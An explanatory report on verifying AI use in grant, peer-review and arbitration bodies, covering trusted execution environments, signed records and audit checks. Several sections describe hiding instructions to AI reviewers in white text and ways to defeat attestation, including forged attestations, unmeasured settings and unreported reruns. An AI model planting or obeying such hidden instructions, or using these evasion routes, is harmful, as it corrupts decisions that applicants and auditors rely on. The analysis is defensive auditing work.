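# Verifiable and inspectable AI systems in oversight and review bodies

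## What would a proof of deliberation have to show?

A review body is a panel, board, committee or auditor that examines a case and gives a ruling, a score or a recommendation. Examples include panels that rank grant applications, researchers who judge conference papers, arbitrators who settle contract disputes, and AI company committees that review a new model's test results before its release. Such bodies have begun to use large language models, AI systems that read and write text, to summarise and score files and draft reasons for decisions. An AI system in this role is verifiable to the extent that an outsider can check afterwards what it did in a given case. It is inspectable if the outsider can also examine and run the model itself.

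A claim has to be definite before anyone can check it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines verification as the ability of developers or third parties to verify claims about an AI system's development, behaviour, capabilities and safety. A funder that announces "our AI-assisted review was conducted properly" is making several claims, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to another.

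### Where review bodies use AI models now

The best-documented case comes from conference peer review. In autumn 2025, AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of a major AI research conference, attached one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 went through each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The batch took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper. The AI reviews carried no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer.

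The organisers saved logs and reports from every stage for auditing. But an author who doubted an AI review would have had little to check, because the organisers withheld the exact prompts to make the system harder to game. Under its agreement with the conference, OpenAI kept no log of inputs or outputs. The organisers, whose conduct an author might want to question, held the remaining logs, and Biswas and colleagues mention no signed or public version of them.

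Other conferences have given AI a smaller role. Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which the computer scientist James Zou and collaborators gave human reviewers AI assistance on roughly 20,000 reviews, which the humans still wrote themselves.

In arbitration, the model comes closer to making the ruling. The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider of private dispute resolution, opened its "AI arbitrator" to construction disputes in November 2025. According to its launch statement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service takes only two-party cases without live witnesses, and both sides must opt in. The model summarises each side's submissions, the parties correct the summaries, and the model drafts an award. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration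 Rules* (2026), a human arbitrator may then approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The service had not issued an award by March 2026, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, so the time savings of 20–25% that the association advertised in October 2025 came from testing rather than decided cases.

A losing party would struggle to reconstruct what the model contributed. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties never see the model's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. The rules let a party buy copies of stored case documents unless the association considers them privileged or confidential, and they bar the parties from calling the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify. The arbitrator signs the final award, but the rules don't provide for a signed record of the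 model's work.

Grant funders are mostly still experimenting with AI. Science|Business reported that the La Caixa Foundation in Spain used a specially trained model to screen out about one in six applications to a biomedical call, with two human reviewers checking the rejections. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, is more cautious. Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI* announces a trial that will compare a model's conclusions on past applications with the original human decisions. The Estonian Research Council also plans a test. In ERR News' *Prorector*, Mari Moora, vice rector for research at the University of Tartu, asks how an applicant could meaningfully challenge a decision influenced by AI output, and how anyone would establish that an error had occurred.

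Her question already matters in practice where evaluators may have used AI on their own initiative. A Polish company complained that outside experts had used third-party AI tools on its bid for European Union funding, and the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into the safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudsman probes risks of AI use in funding proposals evaluation*. In Croatia, the appeals committee of the national science foundation looked into complaints about the 2026 grant round but could report only a "justified suspicion" that reviewers had written with AI tools, according to srednja.hr's *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte*. A committee that has only the text of a review can hardly establish more than suspicion.

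AI companies also use models in their own safety reviews. Staff commonly have one model grade another's answers in safety tests, and the people who decide on a release read the scores.

### Weights, hashes, signatures and degrees of openness

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes. Anyone who has the file of weights can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Under the widely used SHA-256 function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Two parties can therefore compare hashes to check quickly whether they hold the same model, application or set of instructions.

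A digital signature ties a document to the holder of a private key, who uses the key to compute the signature from the document. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a funder signs its score reports, an applicant can detect any edits made after signing. The check covers only the origin and integrity of the text, so a false report can carry a valid signature.

Models differ in how much of them outsiders can get hold of:

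- With a closed model, only the developer holds the weights. GPT-5, which AAAI-26 used, is an example: the organisers sent text to OpenAI and got text back.
- With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, though the training data may be secret. Google's Gemma 3 is one.
- A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and intermediate versions, as the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI do.

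How useful a hash is to an outsider depends on how much of the model is open. If the developer of a closed model published the hash of its weights, and there were trustworthy evidence of which weights each run used, applicants could learn that the same model had handled every file, but not what sort of model it was. If the weights are open, applicants can download them, compute the hash themselves and try the model on test cases. If the training data is also open, they can search it for material such as the funder's earlier decisions.

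In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) argues that a funder should keep its model and scoring criteria confidential, because applicants who know them will write for the model instead of improving the science. He proposes a signed record that an auditor could check without seeing the weights, but no working system exists yet. A funder that chose a downloadable model would lose some of the protection he intends, because applicants could test proposals on their own copy.

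### Seven claims inside one decision

Bicakci claims only that his record would certify that the approved model processed the unmodified input using the approved criteria, and that nobody changed the output afterwards. It would not show whether the evaluation was fair or scientifically correct. A full proof of deliberation would need to show more than this record does.

A marine biologist asks a national science foundation for €180,000 to replant seagrass in a polluted bay. The foundation has announced that a named model will score every application from 1 to 5 under stated instructions and that a five-member panel will then decide. The model's report gives her project a 2 for feasibility, with the stated reason that the plan lacks a sample-size calculation, and the panel turns her down. To prove that it deliberated well and in the way it announced, the foundation has to establish seven things.

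1. The declared model ran. A contractor may have substituted a smaller model to save money.
2. The model read the whole file under the declared instructions. The biologist did include a sample-size calculation, in an appendix, and the software that converted her PDF into plain text may have dropped it. Or somebody may have added a line to the instructions that favours large universities.
3. Nobody altered the output. The model may have given a 4, which an official changed to a 2.
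4. No other run was hidden. An official may have put the application through the model five times, received 4, 4, 3, 4 and 2, and filed the last result.
5. The stated reasons were the real ones. The report blames the missing calculation, but perhaps the model marks down applicants from little-known institutions and would have given a 2 anyway.
6. The human members weighed the output. They may have had sixty files and one afternoon, and copied the 2 into the minutes.
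7. The ruling was sound. The project may have deserved the money even if everything else was in order.

Bicakci lists a substituted model, a filtered application and an altered score as threats. Applicants might also hide instructions to the model in their own files, which would defeat the claim that the model worked under the declared instructions. Whether the model reads the whole file depends partly on the software that prepares the file for it. The AAAI-26 organisers found in early tests that the model misread equations and tables in PDFs, so they added a second program to convert each paper into structured text.

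His list omits the hidden run, which is a serious gap. In the seagrass case, the signed record of the 2 would be genuine, but so would the four records the official threw away. Banning second runs would not be practical. At AAAI-26, the software retried failed calls up to five times, and the organisers reprocessed a few papers whose graphics had caused trouble. The foundation would have to account for every run, including those it had good reason to discard.

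A report can omit findings from the analysis behind it without anyone intending it. Biswas and colleagues tested their system on papers in which they had planted errors. The stage that assessed significance caught 53% of the planted errors of that type, but the final reviews named only 45%, so some findings were lost between the analysis and the finished text. This is a milder problem than a report that gives false reasons to hide the real ones, but in both cases an authentic report misleads its reader about the process that produced it.

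A Canadian judgment of April 2026 shows that the law can treat the last two claims separately. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitral award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the court rejected the applicants' argument that the award was wrong in law on a matter of public policy, because an arbitrator's error of law is no ground for annulment. It annulled the award because the arbitrator had delegated part of his decision to AI. The court left arbitrators free to use AI as an aid, so an award's validity can depend on how the arbitrator used it, which is hard to tell from a document.

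Influence also doesn't prove deliberation, because someone can adopt an AI review's view without reading the review. Someone can also read it closely and reject it, so influence doesn't measure how many people weighed it. In the AAAI-26 survey, only 13.8% of the responding reviewers and committee members agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, but others may have weighed it too.

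### What "proof" means for each claim

A signature check gives a yes-or-no answer about whether a record has changed since it was signed, provided the private key stayed secret and the mathematics is sound. Signing hardware can extend this check to the model and instructions it loaded, provided one trusts the manufacturer. This kind of proof suits the claims that the declared model was used, that it received a particular input and that its output was not altered.

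In a repeated run, the biologist's auditor runs the model again with the same weights, instructions and file, and checks whether it gives the same score of 2. The auditor need not trust the foundation's computers, but does need the weights, which rules out closed models unless the developer cooperates. Models also usually pick their words partly at random, so the auditor needs the original random settings, and small numerical differences between machines can still change the result. A match is good evidence that the declared model could have produced the filed score from that file, but it would not reveal the four runs the official discarded.

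There is no key to check that would show whether the ruling is sound, and rerunning a biased model reproduces the bias. The evidence is expert opinion and, years later, the state of the seagrass. Experts also disagree with each other. The Croatian appeals committee found that reviewers' average scores sometimes still differed by six points or more after a round meant to reconcile them, and that three reviewers might score a single criterion 5, 5 and 2. A body can give good grounds for such a judgement, but another competent panel could decide differently on the same grounds.

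The claims about real reasons and human attention need another kind of evidence. An auditor could resubmit the seagrass application under the name of a famous university and see whether the score changes. The result would raise or lower confidence in the stated reason but wouldn't settle whether it was the real one. Evidence of the panel members' attention includes minutes, the time they spent on the file, and their own testimony. Parties to an AI-led arbitration give up such testimony when they accept the rules.

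## How does attested hardware show which model ran?

The seagrass foundation has to show that the model it announced is the one that scored the application. An auditor who logs in to the foundation's server and looks at the files learns little, because whoever administers the machine controls what it displays. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a chip that isolates a program from the machine's operator. It is designed to let an auditor check what software was loaded without relying on the operator. At start-up, the chip takes a hash of the software and its settings, called the measurement, and signs it with a key that the operator cannot read. The signed statement is called an attestation.

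Chipmakers built TEEs largely so that customers could process data on rented computers without revealing it to the owner. The type now common in AI work is the confidential virtual machine, a complete virtual computer whose memory the host machine cannot read. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes one such system, which runs language models on the company's servers to summarise users' messages. Meta says it cannot read those messages. Each user's phone checks the server before sending anything, much as an auditor would check the foundation's server.

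### From the fused key to the signed report

Meta's servers use AMD processors. AMD fuses a unique secret into each one, and a small security processor on the same chip derives a signing key from that secret and the version numbers of the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software). A chip rolled back to older firmware signs with a different key, so a verifier can reject it.

When the virtual machine starts, the security processor computes the measurement, a hash of the first software to load: the firmware, the core of the operating system, a small start-up program and the command line that launches them. The start-up program contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks the file system against it before continuing. The file system in turn contains the software that checks each application. To substitute a different file system, an attacker would have to change the hash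 stored in the start-up program, which would change the measurement.

Other designs keep a running total. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes this method in an analysis written for the technical governance fellowship of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The chip has a register for the total, and each stage of the start-up adds the hash of the next piece of software to it:

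*m*ᵢ = H(*m*ᵢ₋₁, H(*s*ᵢ))

Here H is the hash function, *s*ᵢ is the software loaded at stage *i*, and *m*ᵢ is the value in the register afterwards. The final value depends on every piece of software and the order in which it was loaded.

The auditor now picks a fresh random number and sends it to the server. The chip signs the number together with the measurement:

*signature* = Sign*ₖ*(*m*, *n*)

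where *k* is the chip's private key, *m* the measurement and *n* the random number. Without *n*, a server could send out the same old report for ever. The security firm Trail of Bits found this weakness when it audited WhatsApp's system before launch. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and connection keys, then used them to run a fake server anywhere. Meta now puts a random value from each new connection into the report. It also includes the hash of a public key generated inside the TEE, which ties the attestation to the encrypted connection that the phone is using.

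The auditor checks the signature with the matching public key, and a chain of certificates gives the auditor reason to believe that the key belongs to a real AMD chip. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the chip's public key. The WhatsApp app has AMD's root key built in, so it can check the chain without relying on Meta. The chip's certificate also records the chip's firmware version. The app that Trail of Bits examined accepted the version number that the firmware reported, which compromised firmware could have falsified. The app now compares that number with the one in the certificate.

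The auditor now has a hash from a genuine chip and needs a reference manifest, the published list of approved hashes, to find out which software it stands for. The foundation would publish its manifest before the grant round opened, with the hashes of the software, the model and the scoring instructions. For WhatsApp, the internet company Cloudflare keeps a log of approved items. NCC Group (2025) noted in a separate audit that these include software images and hashes of the instructions given to the model. If the hashes match, the auditor knows that a genuine chip answered at the time of the request and had started with the listed software.

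### From the processor to the model

The start-up measurement doesn't normally cover the model's weights, which load later. In Meta's system, software inside the virtual machine checks the model file's hash against the log before loading the file. The software then adds the hash to a bundle of evidence, and the chip signs a hash of the whole bundle. The evidence about the model is therefore indirect, because the chip measures the software that checks the model, not the model itself. An auditor has to read that software's code to know that it checks the model correctly.

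Meta keeps its models and instructions private, so outsiders cannot examine what lies behind the logged hashes, as they could with an open-weight model.

Even hashing the weights leaves room for mistakes. Gloria Z points out that a scheme may fail to fix the order of the numbers, or may take the hash too early in loading. Many operators compress a model's weights as they load them, to save memory. If the scheme hashes the weights before they are compressed, a contractor could load the approved file, pass the check and then compress the weights so heavily that the scores change. Two models that behave differently would then share a hash without anyone having broken the hash function.

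Most of a large language model's computation runs on graphics chips (GPUs), which have their own memory, firmware and keys. NVIDIA's H100, the GPU in Meta's system, runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and it measures that firmware as it starts. The virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU and compares it with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. It shuts down if they differ; if they match, the processor and the GPU set up an encrypted channel between them. The auditor can rely on the processor's attestation for the GPU too, as long as the measured software makes this check. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's software at first made no security checks on the GPUs.

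Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the file stays encrypted until it reaches the GPU, so the processor only passes it along and doesn't need a TEE. For AI chips without built-in protection, the paper describes the opposite arrangement, in which the processor's TEE extends to cover the chip.

The largest models don't fit on a single GPU, so operators split them across several, which exchange partial results many times for every word the model produces. Each GPU needs its own attestation, and the links between GPUs need protection. On NVIDIA's H100, those links are unencrypted. Meta accepts the risk for now, partly because the links are very fast and nobody sells equipment to tap them. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid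 (2026) ran a model with 229 billion weights on four and on eight Blackwell B200 chips with encrypted links, and a model with 397 billion weights on eight.

A model spread over several servers is harder to protect. Ordinarily, a GPU can send data almost directly to a GPU in another server. Asad and Grunseid explain that the protected mode blocks this route, so the data has to go through the CPUs in both servers. This requires slow encrypted copying, though they did not measure the delay. A new standard for attaching devices securely to a virtual machine could restore the direct route, but the necessary support wasn't yet available for their hardware. A review body can avoid the problem by choosing a model that fits in one server. Such a model can still have several hundred billion weights.

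### What a measurement can miss

The WhatsApp audit found gaps even though Meta had expert engineers. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of high severity, after 12 weeks of work. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly before launch. It left the other eight, all minor, unfixed and gave its reasons for each.

Several of the serious problems concerned data that the virtual machine loaded without measuring it. For instance, it loaded configuration files after the chip had taken the hash, so a malicious insider could have used them to make the system load extra code without failing attestation. The measurement also left out the hardware description that the host gives the operating system, and a false description could have given invented devices access to protected memory. Trail of Bits reports that Meta now restricts what the configuration files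 can contain and checks the hardware description during start-up.

On the foundation's server, code of this kind could change a 4 to a 2 before the result left the TEE. The culprit might not need to add code. Gloria Z says a measurement has to cover every feature flag and launch argument that affects the model's behaviour. For example, a launch argument might set the maximum length of a file. If somebody lowered it, the software would cut off the biologist's appendix, including her sample-size calculation, even though the approved model was running on approved software.

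The measurement describes the machine at launch, but software can change afterwards. Gloria Z notes that an attacker who takes over the running operating system could replace programs or alter settings. A program in the measured image may also never run, which matters if that program logs each review. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, partly addresses these problems by including a commitment to the configuration file in the measured start-up command. The first program to run then enforces the configuration. Engineers also leave remote login and tools for installing new software out of the image, to limit what an intruder can do.

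People review source code, but the chip hashes the compiled program. Compiling the same code twice often produces different files, and therefore different hashes, for example because the compiler records the time. If an auditor reads all of the foundation's code, compiles it and gets a different hash, they cannot tell whether the cause is a harmless timestamp or an added instruction. A reproducible build fixes the version of every tool and library in advance, so that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file.

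Few projects have builds that outsiders can fully reproduce. Trail of Bits found that outsiders could not reproduce Meta's images, and says full reproducibility is still difficult after Meta's improvements. Meta instead gives researchers the compiled programs to inspect. Another common substitute is a trusted builder such as GitHub Actions, a service that compiles the code and signs a statement about where the result came from. The auditor then has to trust GitHub. The same difficulty applies to the software that runs an open model, but not to the model's weights, which are data and need no compiling.

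For a review body, the most important gap is that an attestation describes only one virtual machine. Gloria Z observes that the host can start another beside it with a different model or no monitoring, and neither machine can detect the other. She is writing about an international treaty on AI development. MIRI's proposed treaty includes a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which an operator could reach in about 100 days by hiding 1% of the capacity of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. She suggests that inspectors could compare declared work with electricity use and network traffic, or demand quick calculations that a GPU can finish in time only if it holds the declared model in memory.

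These methods would hardly help the biologist. A single AI review takes so little computing that a meter would not register one extra run. The official who ran the review of her application five times could have used an attested machine every time, or done the earlier runs on a laptop, and the attestation on the filed score would still be genuine. Protection against hidden runs has to come from rules on how the panel records its runs.

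### What the auditor has to trust

The certificate chain ends with the manufacturer. Anyone who obtained a chip's private key, or who could certify new keys in AMD's name, could sign any measurement without owning the chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore require the service provider to guarantee that the root key has not leaked and that the hardware measures correctly, but an auditor has no practical way to test either guarantee.

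The chips' designs are also closed. Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem with TEEs, because outsiders cannot examine the circuits, the factories or the supply chain. Chip makers do sometimes allow outside reviews. Google and Intel spent five months in 2025 reviewing TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, and Intel patched five vulnerabilities as a result, according to Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration*. AMD has disclosed a flaw that let a local administrator load malicious low-level code into the processor. AMD's attestation report shows whether a machine has the fix, so a verifier can refuse machines that lack it.

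Such discoveries affect old decisions as well as new ones. If the biologist appeals two years after her rejection, researchers may by then have found a serious flaw in the firmware version named in her attestation. The signature would still be valid, but the appeal body would have to ask whether anyone could have known of the flaw and exploited it when she was rejected.

Physical access is a separate weakness. In 2025, researchers with cheap equipment and physical access to the machine forged attestations from current server chips, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the company still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. Intel had previously explained that its memory encryption does not protect against them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments*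 (2025) also puts them out of scope and announces no plans for a fix. AMD did release a fix in December 2025 for a different flaw that also required physical access. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that fix as an extra layer of defence and still places the attack outside what the product promises to stop.

Chipmakers' own statements contradict a company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a guide to AI security, repeats the claim, so buyers may believe it.

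This exclusion is awkward for a review body because, if the foundation keeps the server in its own building, the organisation whose conduct is in doubt has custody of the evidence. The usual safeguards, locked cages and cameras, deter dishonest employees and visitors but do little against the building's owner. The foundation would do better to rent the machine from a cloud company that has no stake in who gets the grant.

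The auditor then needs to know that the attestation came from a chip in that company's data centre. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's app lacked this check. It accepted any AMD processor of the right kind, so an attacker could have used one compromised elsewhere. Meta has since published the identities of its authorised machines in an external log. In the foundation's case, the cloud company should draw up the list of authorised machines, since the foundation could list a chip on its own premises.

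A second reply is to spread trust across several manufacturers. Gloria Z suggests that a scheme could involve more keys, and doubts that parties to a treaty would accept chips whose makers all had their headquarters in one country. The foundation could, for example, require matching scores from an Intel machine and an AMD machine. Meta's combination of an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU doesn't provide this protection, because each manufacturer's key covers a different part of the system and a failure in either one breaks the chain. Using chips from two makers also would not help much if they were kept in the same basement.

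Open hardware is the longer-term reply. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for the security parts of a chip, and some are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. Outsiders can check a published design for errors, though they still cannot easily check that the factory followed it. Gloria Z is optimistic about these projects and thinks most weaknesses of TEEs can be fixed with effort, but she sees no settled solution to the manufacturers' control over keys. One candidate would derive each key from tiny physical irregularities in the chip, so no company would have to generate it.

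The strength of attestation as evidence depends on whom the auditor suspects. A contractor who swaps in a cheaper model to save money is unlikely to forge a chip's signature, so attestation from a well-run cloud service is strong evidence against that kind of cheating. Attestation is much weaker evidence against a foundation that owns the hardware and is willing to commit fraud.

### The cost in speed

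Published figures for how much encryption slows current GPUs range from almost nothing to nearly 40%. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, compared the same type of rented machine with and without protection. The unprotected machine produced 17.7% more text per second with Mistral-7B, a model of 7 billion weights, and 21.1% more with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of about 30 billion weights, so protection reduced output by about 15% and 17%. With protection, users also waited 21.8% and 27.8% longer for the first word.

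Under protection, the larger model's throughput also stopped rising sooner, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of about 40. Wang and colleagues advise operators of similar machines to reserve 15–25% more capacity as a starting point. They tested only two models on one GPU and did not trace the delay to a particular component, so their figures don't show how much of the loss better software would recover.

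On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid suggest that software setup could account for most of the performance loss from turning on protection. They found a loss of about 1–3% in well-configured systems and 30–40% with standard software. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field that benefits from low reported losses, but they describe their method in detail and changed only the protection between paired runs.

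They trace the loss to two causes. First, every command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer under protection. One widely used program for running models issues about 185 commands per step of text generation, which adds more than 2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay, and in a synthetic test, bundling reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Second, standard software makes the GPU wait while each new piece of text travels back to the processor. An 8-billion-weight model lost 34–39% of its output this way, whereas a 72-billion-weight model on corrected software lost less than 1% in most tests.

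The other cause is encrypting the links between GPUs, which reduces the links' capacity by roughly 10–18%. Software cannot remove this loss. The 229-billion-weight model's throughput fell by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Throughput fell by 10–13% in training, which moves far more data between GPUs.

A panel has an unusual workload of long files and short reports. Reading a file requires heavy traffic between GPUs, and a short report leaves little writing time over which to spread the added time. With reports of 256 tokens (word fragments, equivalent to just under 200 words), the 229-billion-weight model lost 9% on files of 4,000 tokens and 14.5% on files of 32,000. When Asad and Grunseid used their recommended settings and let the model write 2,048 tokens about a 32,000-token file, they could not measure any loss. They did not time the attestation or the protected machine's start-up.

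Speed is therefore unlikely to be the reason a review body adopts or rejects attested hardware. The AAAI-26 reviews took less than a day, and at 39% lower speed, a one-day batch would take about a day and fifteen hours.

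## How would a panel's AI reviewer produce a checkable record?

An attestation shows which model a machine had loaded, but the marine biologist also wants to know what that model did with her application. To show her, the foundation needs an attested record, a signed file that links her application, the model, its instructions and its output. In April 2026, Bicakci proposed a way for grant funders to produce one. His proposal contains no measurements, and he advises funders to measure the added cost and delay themselves.

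A funder that relies on a large commercial provider could not adopt the design today. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which controls on AI models in use are feasible, found that Google's and Amazon's model services did not offer attested runs and that Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such service. It attributes this to the companies' product decisions, since the technology exists, and suggests that providers could meet a regulator's requirement to offer attested runs within two or three years. Until large providers offer them, the foundation would probably have to run an open-weight model on rented hardware or use a small specialist provider.

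### From the biologist's PDF to the public log

The foundation's submission system first hashes the PDF exactly as the biologist sent it. A cleaning program then reads every layer of the file, including metadata, comments and revision history, and keeps only the section structure and the text a human reader would see. It deletes invisible characters, flags phrases that look like instructions to a model, and lists its findings in a cleaning report. It then hashes the cleaned text and writes both hashes to a log. All these steps happen outside the TEE.

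Next, the TEE starts, and the chip measures the software, weights, scoring criteria and instructions and signs the result. An outside verifier compares this signed measurement with the reference manifest. When the foundation adopted its policy, it signed that manifest and placed it in a public log, so it cannot secretly change what it approved.

Inside the TEE, the software checks the cleaned text against the logged hash. It joins the instructions, the criteria and the application into one input, hashes that input and runs the model on it. The model outputs a score for each criterion, reasons, an estimate of its uncertainty, a list of weaknesses and points for the human reviewers to look at.

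Before anything leaves the TEE, the software assembles a record *E* with eight fields:

- the hash of the original file
- the hash of the cleaned text
- the hash of the full input to the model
- the hash of the output
- the measurement
- the attestation
- a timestamp from an outside authority
- the output itself

The TEE then adds Sign*ₖ*(*E*), where *k* is a new private key it generates for each session. Bicakci says the attestation certifies this key, but his formula for the attestation contains only the measurement, a random number and a time. Anyone building the system would have to add a hash of the matching public key to the attestation, as Meta does for WhatsApp.

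Finally, the foundation writes the record to an append-only log. The log arranges its entries in a tree. Each hash in the tree is computed from the two below it, up to a single hash at the top. Anyone who saved an earlier top hash can demand proof that the current log still contains everything it did then. Proving that a particular record is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes.

Because the record contains the full output, a public log would reveal the biologist's scores. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system for repeatable model runs that avoids this problem. The operator encrypts the request and the output, and posts them with a signed receipt that contains only their hashes.

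### What an appeal board can check

According to Bicakci, anyone who has the record, the manifest and the chipmaker's certificates can make five checks:

1. The attestation carries a valid signature that leads back to the manufacturer.
2. The measurement matches the manifest, so the machine loaded the approved model, criteria and instructions.
3. The output matches its hash.
4. The hash of the original file matches the file in the foundation's submission system.
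5. The timestamp comes from a trusted authority and is earlier than the dispute.

The output check compares two fields of the same record, and a forger could change both, so it proves nothing unless the board also verifies the TEE's signature over the whole record. That step is missing from the list. The file check relies on the foundation's own submission system, so the biologist should keep a hash of what she sent.

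None of the five checks uses the hash of the cleaned text or of the full input, although these two hashes matter most to her complaint. If the cleaning program dropped her appendix, the record would still pass all five checks, and the board would have to compare the cleaned text with her PDF to find the omission. If the board suspected that an official had cut the text by hand, it could run the cleaning program again and compare hashes.

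Bicakci assumes auditors can verify the cleaning, but his manifest doesn't list the cleaning program. He says the cleaning report belongs in the record, yet the fields the TEE signs don't include it, so an official could rewrite it without invalidating the signature. Adding hashes of the program and the report would fix this in theory. Moving the cleaning into the TEE would be stronger, but the protected software would then have to open files made by strangers.

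Bicakci names six threats, and his design meets some of them better than others:

| Threat | The design's answer | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants write for the model | Keep the model and criteria secret | Partly, because gaming carries over between models |
| Applicants hide instructions in the file | Clean the file and report what was found | Partly, because no filter catches every trick |
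| Someone changes the score after the run | TEE's signature | Yes, if the board verifies it |
| The wrong model or criteria are loaded | Compare the measurement with the manifest | Yes, if the manifest is trustworthy |
| Someone filters the application before the model reads it | Hashes of the original and cleaned text | Only if the board checks the cleaning |
| The machine's operator reads the model or files | Encrypted memory | Mostly, though physical attacks and indirect leaks remain |

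The record gives good evidence that the declared model ran and that nobody altered its output, which are two of the seven claims the foundation has to establish. It also shows which instructions the model received. Unless someone checks the cleaning, it does not show that the model read the whole file. It preserves the stated reasons but does not show that they were the real ones. It also cannot show that the ruling was sound or that the panel, which records its decision separately, considered the output at all.

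Some funders would not accept an AI reviewer's score, however well the record documented it. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) bars reviewers from asking an AI system for any assessment of a proposal's merit, even with a tool that discloses nothing to outsiders. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can address the council's concern about confidentiality, but not its objection to delegating the judgement.

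### Instructions hidden in the application

An applicant can hide instructions to the model in white text on a white page, where a human reader won't notice them. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) counts 18 research manuscripts that contained such instructions in July 2025, ranging from simple demands for praise to detailed evaluation frameworks. In August 2026, Techdirt's *prompt injection* page carried a report on a litigant without a lawyer who hid instructions in court filings and hid more after being caught.

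The evidence on whether hidden instructions sway AI reviewers is mixed. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one simple command of the kind found in real papers and found no clear effect, because the model gave the paper a very high rating even without it. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), which draws on real review data, found a high risk of manipulation. The Dutch research funder NWO forbids applicants to hide instructions, even though it also forbids its reviewers to use AI. According to Punt's *NWO verbiedt geheime AI-opdrachten bij subsidieaanvraag* (2026), a spokesperson said NWO couldn't rule out that some reviewers would use AI anyway.

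Someone other than the author can add hidden text to a paper. The organisers of NeurIPS 2026, a large AI conference, hid instructions in submitted papers to catch reviewers who gave the papers to chatbots. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, found the instructions after converting papers to Word and at first rejected one paper because he blamed its authors. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found them in the organisers' version of her own paper. A public hash of each file as submitted would have shown that someone later changed it.

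### Runs that nobody reports

The official who ran the biologist's application five times and filed only the result of 2 could satisfy all five checks. The design sends each record to the log only after it has left the TEE, so the official can withhold the unwanted ones, and the design does not count the runs.

Suppose the official wants a score that the model gives with probability *p* in any one run. The chance of getting it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 20%, the official has a 67% chance of getting the score in five runs and an 89% chance in ten.

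Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes the same weakness in attested audits of software, where a developer can run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. Imamura proposes that the recipient prescribe the audit's settings. This wouldn't stop the official, because a language model can give different scores under identical settings.

AI reviewers often score the same paper differently from one run to the next. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, had four open-weight models review 984 language-technology papers three times under the same instructions. The three scores were not all the same in 40.5% of cases, and they differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale in 22.1%. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), several models reviewed each of ten papers ten times. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average,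 was about 0.5 rating points for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In *APRES* (2026), repeated AI committees agreed with each other more than human conference committees had. However, an AI reviewer can be secretly rerun ten times in an afternoon, which is not possible with a human panel.

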